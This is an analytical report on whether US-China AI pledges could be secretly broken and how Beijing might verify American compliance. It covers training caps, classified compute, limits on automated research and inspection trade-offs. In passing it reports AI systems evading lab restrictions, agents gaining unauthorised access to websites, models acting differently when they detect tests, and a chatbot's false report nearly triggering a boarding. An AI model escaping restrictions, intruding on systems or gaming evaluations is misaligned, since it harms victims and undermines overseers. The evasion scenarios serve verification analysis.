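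The incident happened before the Shenzhen meeting, but it is a good test of what Bessent says the presidents agreed there. People were involved at every step, since an analyst sent the report, commanders acted on it and other officials stopped them. If that is enough, the United States would have kept its word even if the boarding had gone ahead. A Chinese official could answer that the key judgment, about what the ship was carrying, came from software, and that nobody checked it until the planes were flying.

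It is also unclear whether boarding one freighter is a "major" action. It is a small operation by American standards, but armed troops seizing a Chinese ship over a nonexistent nuclear cargo could have started a war. Bessent's first wording, "any military decisions", would cover the boarding, but his two later wordings might not.

The public learned about the ship roughly four to six months after the event, and only because people with knowledge of a secret operation talked. They also told CNN that similar errors had happened before, but the public has no details of those.

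### Notice of serious incidents

The United States would break a pledge to give prompt notice of serious incidents if it knew of one and kept quiet. A lab's security team and a handful of officials, perhaps twenty people in all, would have to know. Whether China found out would depend mainly on where the damage occurred.

Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for notice is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If an American agent got into a Chinese bank, the bank would have server logs, and Chinese investigators could start work the same day. They might not learn whose agent it was. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whose agent was responsible when it announced its break-in. Showing that Washington had known and said nothing would be harder still. The best evidence of that kind in 2026 came from Australia, where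 parliament obtained the emails showing when officials and OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. The Chinese government can't make an American agency hand over its emails, so it could know the details of an incident and still be unable to prove a breach of the pledge.

Incidents without a foreign victim are much easier to hide. Speaking to VOA, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished deliberate attacks using AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. When a model gets around its restrictions inside a lab, the traces stay on the lab's computers. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the public that its long-horizon model had done this.

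The cargo ship might not count as an incident. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and the ship continued its voyage. Yet a crisis channel ought to handle a false report that nearly sent American troops onto a Chinese vessel. The channel didn't exist that spring, so nobody had a duty to use it. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command had issued a statement when Hindustan Times reported the story. If the governments limit the channel to actual damage, Washington could stay silent about the next near miss without breaking its pledge.

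### What outsiders can see of computing

A limit on training would be harder to break unseen, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. They draw as much electricity as a town and give off nearly all of it as heat. Proposals for AI treaties rely heavily on these physical signs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite and infrared images, monitoring of energy use, and customs data on chips among the ways to find data centres that a country has not declared.

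The research group Epoch AI already does much of this from public information, as its *Methodology* explains. Its researchers pick up leads from news reports and company announcements, then look for the site in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

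Permits add details that an image can't show. Diesel generators pollute, so American companies normally need an air-quality permit for them, and many local governments put the permit documents online. These can include the number of generators, blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI also uses records of chip sales to estimate how many chips of each type a company owned at a given time, and infers from that what is probably inside its newest buildings.

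The estimate of how much electrical power a site's computers can draw falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. In September 2026 the largest operational site on the list was Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis, at about 946 MW. By 6 November a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Beijing can read this list, buy the same images and take better ones with its own satellites.

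But Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that the list covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 percent. That is up from the 15 percent that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted for November 2025, but perhaps half of all AI chips are still in buildings that aren't on the list. Sites under 100 MW are the hardest to find. Some larger ones are hard to measure because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

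The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company statements for one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that the announcements didn't always match what the images showed. Satellite images are therefore a useful check on company claims, but they don't show the chips, and a small or medium-sized data centre may occupy an ordinary building in a city. Even when Epoch AI has a site's power capacity right, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site, because companies often keep their rental deals secret.

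### A training run inside one site

Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, the size above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. An American lab decides to break the limit over 90 days, using Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format, and large runs might average 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the lab needs

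10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 32,000 chips

At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and other equipment, the run draws about 45 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. At that rate, the run would draw 42 MW.

The forbidden run would use about 5 percent of Colossus 2. Anyone can see the building in satellite images, but the run would share it with customers' questions and permitted research. If the lab used the whole site, and the site held only H100s, the run would finish in less than five days.

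The estimate is probably too high for a modern lab. Epoch AI believes that most leading runs now use 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 do almost twice as many operations per second. At the same 40 percent, the run would need about 16,000 chips and 23 MW. Taking six months instead of three would halve both figures, and newer chips do more work per watt. A data centre built only for this run would be well below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking American sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, so inspectors would have many sites to check.

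A higher limit would make cheating harder. Under the original assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations would need about 320,000 chips and 450 MW, almost half of Colossus 2's power, and only a few sites in the world could host it. Outsiders would know which sites to watch, but they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

Heat and electricity use don't reveal much about whether a data center is training a model. An infrared image shows that the chips are busy, but they are also busy when answering customers' questions. Training does leave one faint signature. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so their power use rises and falls in step, sometimes enough for a utility to notice. But operators try to smooth out these swings because they strain the grid, and the Chinese government has no right to read an American utility's meters.

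Chip sales would not reveal the run, because an American lab would use chips it already had. A country that started from nothing would have to order tens of thousands, and the seller, the shippers and customs officials would have records.

Only two or three hundred people seem to need to know about a secret training run: the team that trains the model, some of the engineers who run the cluster, a few executives and, if the government is involved, a few officials. Technicians who replace failed chips don't need to know what the chips are computing. The public heard of the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result eleven days after its training began, but only because OpenAI wanted credit for the mathematics.

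Monitors might also discover a forbidden run too late. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks such runs are visible enough to be worth monitoring. But he warns that a system which discovers a forbidden run after the lab has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A ninety-day run would be shorter than most of the disclosure lags in the accidents of 2026, so a lab could probably finish before anyone outside heard about it, and the trained model would fit on a few storage drives.

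Here too, the two sides could know all the facts and still disagree about whether the pledge had been broken. A lab might use 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and describe these as two runs, each under the limit. It might split the work among several companies, which Daley treats as a problem of accounting. Or it might stay under the limit honestly and still get a much stronger system, because better methods need less computing and reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer. The two sides would have to define a "run" in the agreement and keep revising the definition.

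### Computing on classified networks

The government is also acquiring a great deal of computing capacity that outsiders may not inspect, and it has announced much of this. In November 2025 Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for its government customers. The plan covers separate data centres for top secret work, secret work, and sensitive but unclassified data, which is handled by GovCloud. Construction was to begin in 2026. Amazon gave only a combined total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the capacity is for classified work.

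The 45 MW run would take up about 3.5 percent of that capacity. insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025) reported that agencies would get tools for training and customising models, not only for using finished ones. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud for intelligence and defence customers. Constantin (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the equipment would go into data centres accredited as SCIFs, the guarded facilities where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence.

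The Pentagon also plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review. At the time, the companies' models could read classified documents but not learn from them. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it rarely and only with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

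None of this would break a cap on large runs, because adapting a finished model to military data normally takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. But the plan would give the government secure places to train models and a staff with clearances. If a lab moved a forbidden run to one of these places, engineers who disclosed it could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, not just sued for breaking an NDA, so they would probably be much less willing to talk.

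The Army is putting commercial data centres on its bases. In March 2026 it chose investment firms to build one at Fort Bliss in Texas, with a planned 3 gigawatts on 1,384 acres, and another at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* quotes an Army spokesperson as saying the developers would provide computing capacity for "our warfighting needs" as rent and could sell the excess commercially.

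These projects are hardly secret. Contracting documents show the exact parcels under consideration at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, including how close they are to people's homes (Nieberg 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In November the Army offered land at nine bases, and it will consider only projects that come with their own power plants (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A foreign analyst could easily see the power plants, but data on the public grid would be of little help. At Fort Bliss the Army and the developers' commercial customers would share one site, and no photograph could show which of them was using a given chip.

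*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to generate power for a data centre in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", on the seabed, though it starts from the position that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the necessary scale. The United States wouldn't need to try either method, because it has more AI data centres on land than any other country, and a secret run would be much less conspicuous in one of those than in an underwater facility.

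### Programs too big to hide

The example so far has been a single lab cheating with spare chips. Someone who trusts American openness could fairly object that a breach worth committing would be much bigger. If Washington agreed to a full pause and then secretly ran a national program to race ahead, it would need several companies, their suppliers, a utility, construction crews, money from Congress and thousands of researchers, and someone involved would reveal it.

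Beijing would almost certainly know about a large new data centre long before anyone switched it on. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a new one-gigawatt site costs more than most weapons programs, and $12 billion of that goes on land, buildings and utility works that neighbours and satellites can see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records could expose a hidden site, because a data centre contains many specialised parts besides its AI chips.

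If all the leading labs pretended to pause while carrying on, they would probably be exposed within a few months. Thousands of researchers would know. For 5,000 people over eighteen months, the leak formula gives a 3 to 65 percent chance of exposure, and AI researchers' behavior so far suggests the higher end of that range. The companies would also watch each other, because a lab that had really stopped would lose a lot of money if a rival continued with the government's approval, and people move between the labs and gossip.

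The argument that outsiders would notice a violation is less convincing if the government lets a single project continue. Data centres would stay hot and busy even during a full pause on training, because people could presumably go on using the models they already had. The project could run on existing computers in a classified region whose existence was already public, so Congress would not have to pay for a new building. The program would be nationally important, but it could have only a few hundred cleared staff, about the size of one lab's training team. Outsiders would have to learn about it from one of the staff, or infer it when the United States produced something beyond the abilities of its public models.

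*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspecting buildings gets harder as a developer spreads its training over many small sites, but that whistleblower programs and records tracking each chip from owner to owner could still work. Such records would also help detect an American breach if Washington let someone outside its own government see them, which no current pledge requires.

### Research that AI does for itself

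A limit on automating AI research would be the easiest of the five to break. A lab would breach it by letting AI systems design, run or interpret more of its experiments than the pledge allowed, or by letting them do so without the required human approval. The lab wouldn't need a new building or new chips, and perhaps not a large training run either.

The computing would blend in with the lab's other work. Even if each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so research agents had an H100 to itself, which probably overstates their needs because one server can handle many requests at once, they would draw about 42 MW. That is nearly the same as the forbidden training run and equally hard to pick out at a large site. The computing would also look exactly like ordinary use of a model, since the agents are just running one.

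A lab could break a 25 percent limit on AI-led research by accident, so there would be no conspiracy for anyone to leak. Hundreds of researchers would see their own part of the work, but perhaps nobody would know that the lab had exceeded the limit. An engineer can tell that agents now write most of her code, but she can't tell whether AI leads 24 or 26 percent of the whole company's research unless somebody adds it up.

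Labs currently publish these figures voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude led 26 percent of its research, which would have broken a pledge to cap the share at 25 percent. But no such cap existed, and one would give labs a reason to stop publishing the figure or to count differently. Loose wording would also weaken a pledge. Anthropic says that people still supervise the work Claude leads, so a pledge to keep research "under human direction" would allow 26 percent and might allow 90.

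Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a lab improving its models unusually fast or publishing more results than its staff could produce. Each sign has innocent explanations, including better chips and more talented staff. An evaluator inside the lab, with access to the logs and an agreed way of counting, could do much better. Trump says the United States leads by a year or more. Without such an evaluator, the breach could easily last longer than that, and a lab that used AI to improve its AI would be extending the lead the whole time.

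### The five pledges compared

The numbers of people in this table are rough guesses, since no one publishes them. The delay is the time until Beijing could learn of the breach from public sources, though spying might reveal it sooner.

| Pledge | Act that would break it | Fewest who must know | Traces outside | Who could see them | Likely delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Software orders a launch that no person decided on | About 100, all with clearances | None before a launch | Some members of Congress; spies | Years or decades | Easy to hide, but little motive; advance orders are arguable |
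| Human involvement in major military actions | Software starts a major operation, or people stop reviewing what it proposes | A few dozen, with clearances | The strikes, but not who approved them | Victims see the strikes; officers and auditors see the logs | Hours for the operation; months or never for the software's part | Easy to hide, and arguable even when known |
| Prompt notice of serious AI incidents | The government knows of an incident and stays silent | About 20 | The victim's server logs, if the harm crosses a border | Victims, independent researchers | Days to months with a foreign victim; months or never without | Hard to hide harm inside China; easy to hide accidents at home |
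| Cap or pause on large training runs | One lab or classified project trains past the limit | 200 to 300 | A data centre that everyone already knows about | Satellites see the building; staff and the cloud provider see the run | Months to years, usually after the run has ended | One run is easy to hide; new sites and a sham pause by every lab are not |
| Limit on automating AI research | A lab gives AI more of the work than the pledge allows | Perhaps nobody, if no one keeps count | Faster progress, which has other explanations | Staff; evaluators inside the lab | A year or more, unless the lab publishes its own figures | Easiest to hide, and arguable without an agreed way of counting |

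## How American secrecy looks from Beijing

Beijing would have much less information than the comparison above assumes when deciding whether to trust an American pledge. No public source shows what China's leaders say in private about American compliance. The best evidence comes from government publications, state media, and scholars close to the government. Some of these texts are meant to persuade foreigners. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and its scholars often write in English.

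Western analysts also guess at what China's leaders think. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable AI from an American lab more than one from a Chinese lab, because American labs rush out models under pressure from investors and rivals. This may be right, but the paper infers it from the Party's interest in staying in power and quotes no Chinese official saying it.

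### What Chinese analysts learn by reading

Chinese analysts have long studied the United States through its publications. In 1991 two intelligence specialists, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published a textbook on collecting foreign military technology. They cited a foreign estimate that public material could supply at least 80 percent of the intelligence a country wants, and thought this was especially true of Western countries. They also described how Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, mistakenly declassified secret reports in the 1970s. They concluded that no government can keep everything secret, but that finding a particular secret depends partly on luck unless someone constantly watches the right places.

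The practice has since become an industry. Recorded Future, an American security company, reported in 2023 that private firms, universities and state institutes were collecting publicly available information about foreign forces for the Chinese military. The company judged that this gave China an advantage, because Western countries publish far more than China does.

Chinese writing on American AI depends heavily on such sources. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, has used American officials' announcements to analyse the Pentagon's Replicator drone program. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University reconstructs American strategy from published plans and executive orders, starting with a 2016 White House report.

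Published rules can also count in Washington's favour. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection, accepts the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as evidence that the United States has institutionalised restraint. He describes what the directive requires but not how officials apply it, which he could not have checked because the yearly reports listing approved and waived weapons go to Congress.

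### Where the openness stops

Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, makes the most careful Chinese argument about what stays hidden. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), she writes that Americans decide which models are dangerous, mostly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products. She adds that when a model is certified as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer alone assessed it, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos depended more on "geopolitical camps than actual safety records". From Beijing's perspective, she says, tests of closed American models can't be separated from the interests of the companies that own them.

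Her complaint about the assessments is too strong for Mythos, since Anthropic published a long report on the model and disclosed that government organisations had tested it. It fits the government's process better. The June order created a classified benchmark, and the Center for American Progress reports that the administration has also kept its framework for reviewing new models secret. Several groups have sued to obtain the framework. In August, AI companies met privately with officials at the White House. Yao Xu of Fudan University then argued in a Shanghai newspaper that the framework treats closed and open models differently, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* (2026). He knew about the meeting from press reports, but nobody had published the rules he was criticising.

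On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, attacked Anthropic as a company that people had come to associate with surveillance and hegemony. The post's main demand, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), was that Washington prove its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive discussion. The account asked whether the United States should investigate its own companies, publish the purposes and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and put them through third-party audits before asking China to restrict model releases.

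The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met this demand, pointing to state investigations of OpenAI and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. But an Illinois auditor will only check a company against its own safety plan. On disclosure, the post had asked about the companies' own mechanisms, but the think tank only predicts that the government will have to release its secret review framework.

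The post also repeated an accusation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that Alibaba banned the tool internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported the problem. Engineers in China could investigate whether the accusation is true by running the program on their own computers and recording what it sends. They can't do that with a model on an American classified network.

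Chinese commentators know a good deal about the Pentagon's AI contracts and draw hostile conclusions from them. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found several who cited Anthropic's weakened promise to pause development as evidence that the state always defeats a company's ethics. As a counterexample, an American court overturned the Pentagon's label on Anthropic in August. Analysts at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance see the company's limits on military use as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. If they are right, a supplier's refusal is weak evidence of what the American government will do, and Beijing would be unwise to count on future refusals.

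The oldest Chinese complaint about American secrecy concerns biological laboratories. In 2021 Chinese diplomats repeatedly demanded that the United States open the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick to international investigators looking for the origin of Covid-19. In March 2022 the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian claimed that the Pentagon controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, citing American data for those in Ukraine. American officials replied that the laboratories belonged to the host countries and that the American program helped secure dangerous germs left over from the Soviet period. The United Nations' disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

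Zhao had no evidence of weapons, and he made the accusation two weeks into Russia's invasion, when it suited Moscow. But it was hard to dispel because the United States had rejected inspections in 2001, partly to protect secret biodefence projects. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, doesn't mention the laboratories, but it calls for a binding agreement to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the kind of agreement Washington had refused.

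### Preparing for the worst

An observer who can't check a rival's intentions may assume they are bad. Dong writes in the Tsinghua collection that in a relationship with little trust, people assume the worst about anything unclear. She was writing about fake videos, but Qi makes a similar point about weapons, saying that each side often sees the other's new deployments of military AI as pressure and spends as much or more to catch up.

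Missile defence is the clearest case of this. The white paper complains that "a certain country" left the ABM and INF treaties and is now building a global missile shield in pursuit of absolute security. Beijing therefore sees even open, lawful withdrawals as reasons to doubt American promises. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, an analysis from the US-based Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that Chinese researchers have long named American missile defence as a main reason for China's growing nuclear arsenal. Chinese planners have to consider whether the shield could stop the few missiles China would have left after an American first strike, even if an American president might see it as purely defensive.

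The white paper's passage on military AI also includes the phrase "worst-case scenarios". The phrase appears beside quality control and risk response, so it may refer to accidents as much as to American plans. This makes it weaker evidence of Chinese thinking than the decades of argument over missile defence.

American talk of winning makes the worst case easier to believe. In May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic argued in a paper that tighter chip controls could help the United States lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Within a week, Tang and Hu (2026) dismissed the argument as commercial and called suppressing foreign competitors contemptible whatever the motive. Their commentary, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, appeared in the science ministry's newspaper. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was about to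 lead the American side in the AI talks, told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Trade measures support the same interpretation. In early September, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Global Times reported that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. A Chinese planner sees both chip rules and safety talks as evidence of whether Washington would keep a promise that reduced its lead, though an American official might answer that the two are separate matters.

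Chinese commentators tend to treat American statements of restraint as marketing and statements about dominance as real intentions. This is partly reasonable, because a country that wanted China to slow down would not gain by boasting that it will never slow down itself. But boasts are also aimed at voters and investors, and Trump's estimate of the American lead could be as self-serving as any company's safety report.

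### Why American checks do not reassure Beijing

The people best placed to discover an American breach work for Americans. Congressional committees and inspectors general report within the government, and the auditors and evaluators now entering the labs will answer to the companies or to Washington. Even an honest inspector general couldn't tell a Chinese diplomat that a classified program complied with a pledge, so Beijing would have to take the White House's word that the inspector had found nothing.

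A Chinese official might still take comfort from silence in the American press. How much comfort depends on how likely a breach would be to leak. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that an American lab is secretly exceeding an agreed limit, and that 500 people would know. If *L* is the chance that the breach would have come out within eighteen months, then after eighteen months of silence the chance of a breach is

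0.3 × (1 − L) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − L) + 0.7]

With Grimes's low leak rate, L is 0.3 percent and the suspicion barely moves, to 29.9 percent. With his high rate, L is 16 percent and the suspicion falls to 26 percent. At the rate estimated from the hack that OpenAI hid in 2023, L is 56 percent and the suspicion falls to 16 percent. So silence is some evidence against a secret program if lab staff are as talkative as they were then, but it is almost no evidence against a program among cleared officials.

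Beijing would have to judge the motive behind any leak. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr read Anthropic's public charge that Chinese companies had copied its models as a lobbying document timed for the company's negotiations with the Pentagon, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Readers that suspicious of a signed statement would hardly trust an anonymous one. A leak indicating that the United States was keeping its pledge would look officially authorised. A leak indicating a breach would be more believable because it would embarrass Washington, but it could also be a bluff meant to make China think American AI was stronger than it was.

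American officials have planned a bluff of this kind. In the early 1980s the Army tested a missile interceptor, and the Pentagon arranged to blow up the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet sensors would record a hit. The Government Accountability Office confirmed the plan in 1994. It found that the Army never had a chance to use the trick, because the early interceptors missed by too much, and that the trick played no part in the successful test of 1984. Americans learned this from their own auditors, which speaks well of American institutions, but they learned it ten years after that test, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

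### What an inspection gives away

If Beijing can't rely on American checks, the United States could let it inspect, but governments rarely agree to this. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in 2020. Two rivals would often both be better off with fewer weapons, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that it isn't cheating. The same access shows where the weapons are, how they work and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure the inspecting side without endangering the inspected one. Coe and Vaynman found this obstacle in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

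Inspections can be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. If a Chinese official proposed inspections of American data centres, and Washington asked for the same access in China, the official would remember that case.

The technology affects how sharp the conflict is. Daley draws on a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else, so satellites can count them without anyone entering a base. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and to find out which, an inspector has to enter the factory and see its commercial secrets. A data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but its use is as hard to determine from outside as a fermenter's.

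If an American lab promised not to use more than 10^26 operations to train any model, a Chinese inspector checking that promise would want to know how many chips the lab has, how they are connected, how busy they were, and which jobs they ran. From the same records, he could work out how much computing the lab needs for a given improvement, how often it runs experiments, and where its equipment limits its progress. He might also learn which buildings handle intelligence work. The US government already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through their public outputs, and would not willingly reveal how those models are made.

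Daley warns that even harmless-looking summaries can reveal a lot. A series of monthly totals would show when a lab's research speeds up or slows down, and a government could keep the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. If Washington responds by giving less data, Beijing remains uncertain and asks for more. Better tools for detecting a breach also make spying easier, so they can make agreement harder.

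On a classified network the problem is worse, because an enemy could exploit the records of review times and rejections that an inspector would need to confirm that humans remain in control. In the earlier hypothetical, thirty officers shared the 340 daily targets of the Iran campaign and had about two hours for each. If China knew this, it could work out that four times as many targets, many of them decoys, would cut each review to half an hour. The rejection rate would show how often the software was wrong, and a few examples of rejected targets would show what fools it.

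Nuclear command is the extreme case. To prove that no software could order a launch, a country would have to show how its launch orders travel, which is what an enemy planning a surprise attack most wants to know. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in the Tsinghua collection, thinks mutual transparency on nuclear forces will be difficult to achieve soon and a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic.

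If the United States leads in AI, Chinese inspectors would learn more in American labs than American inspectors would in Chinese ones, especially as the leading Chinese labs already publish many of their models. But China also has something to protect, because an honest count of its advanced chips would let Washington judge how well American export controls were working.

### What the United States could show cheaply

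Some evidence would tell Beijing something about compliance without giving much else away.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would leave open | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and an agreed text | What Washington thinks it has promised | Whether anyone obeys | Very little |
| Declarations of large data centres and training runs | A claim that satellites and later leaks can contradict | Secret runs inside declared sites | The rough pace of a lab's work |
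| Incident notices | Willingness to admit a fault | Incidents that neither the lab nor a victim noticed | A security flaw, if the notice comes before the repair |
| Joint tests of released models | How a model behaves on agreed tests | Unreleased models | Test methods that could help someone build the capability |
| Tamper-evident records | Which model ran, and with which tools | Computers without such records | Patterns in the work over time |

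The easiest way for Washington to reassure Beijing would be to publish its rules. It could release its own text of the Shenzhen understanding, define "involved", and publish a list of banned military uses like the one that accompanied Biden's memorandum, which apparently did no harm while it was public. Beijing should value this by its own standard. On nuclear weapons, the white paper argues that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and offers China's promise never to use them first as an example. But Dong concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance, and the same must apply to an American pledge read in Beijing.

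Declarations can be false or incomplete, as the American biodefence declarations were. They are useful mainly because they make it easier to prove that someone lied. If a lab had to declare every run above the limit, a leaked log of an undeclared run would show that it had broken the pledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines declarations with inspections. According to China's State Council Information Office, China has declared more industrial facilities than any other member and had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian factories. So Beijing does accept foreign inspectors even in industries with trade secrets, at least under a treaty that binds everyone.

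Qi has proposed a short template for incident notices that leaves out blame. A government would state when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident it was about who was responsible, whether someone might have faked the evidence, and what it had done to contain the problem. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. A notice about damage that Chinese victims had already found would prove little. Washington would have proved more by reporting that American troops nearly boarded a cargo ship because of a chatbot's false report, since Beijing might never have learned of it otherwise and the admission would have been embarrassing.

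Joint tests would probably reassure Beijing more about the competence of American testers than about anything else. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that experts can usually tell in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, even if they trust none of its promises. He adds that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it, and that the two sides may have to discuss general approaches instead of techniques. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks simply showing China what Americans are observing would influence it. The think tank suggests briefing the Chinese side on the Hugging Face attack and taking its questions.

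Dong wants to go beyond conversation, with repeatable tests by third parties before a model's release and records that nobody can alter unnoticed afterwards. She warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a single certificate isn't enough. Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights. Daley cites work that reduced what such proofs reveal in six narrow tasks, but notes that nobody has shown it would hold up against a hostile state. Even a flawless record proves only what happened on the computers that kept it, so it can't rule out a second cluster.

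An international group of seismologists and other scientists spent about two decades developing methods later used in the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley thinks that is too slow for AI and proposes short cycles of testing that begin before any agreement.

### China's secrecy is wider

Americans usually reply that China hides more, and the evidence for this is strong. China doesn't publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, and in July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 unannounced missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. It is also hard to imagine a Chinese news outlet filing a lawsuit like the Intercept's over the Pentagon's AI contracts.

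Xiao admits that Beijing has not publicly said what it wants from the new AI dialogue. According to Asia Society, China also has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, so even a willing Chinese government might not know what its own labs had.

China isn't completely opaque, though. In a 2021 report, researchers at Georgetown University used public procurement records to study 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment. Many leading Chinese labs also release their models openly, which a Chinese commentary translated by East View Press presents as the alternative to AI being a game for rich countries. But released models don't show what the Chinese military is doing with AI.

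China is more secretive than the United States, which gives Washington good reason to distrust Chinese promises but doesn't help Beijing judge American ones. A Chinese planner trying to work out whether software has begun approving American strikes is no better informed because an American planner would find it even harder to answer the same question about China. The comparison does matter for judging which country takes the bigger risk by signing, and on that point the United States has more reason to complain.

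Washington knows less about China than Beijing knows about the United States, so it would gain more from an equal exchange. American companies already publish the location and approximate size of many large data centres, and an American declaration would mostly confirm what Chinese analysts can read. The same declaration from Beijing could tell Washington things that it now has to guess from satellite images. Beijing would therefore have reason to refuse, though Washington would learn something from a refusal too. But American officials can hardly ask for the exchange while they argue that their own country is already open enough.
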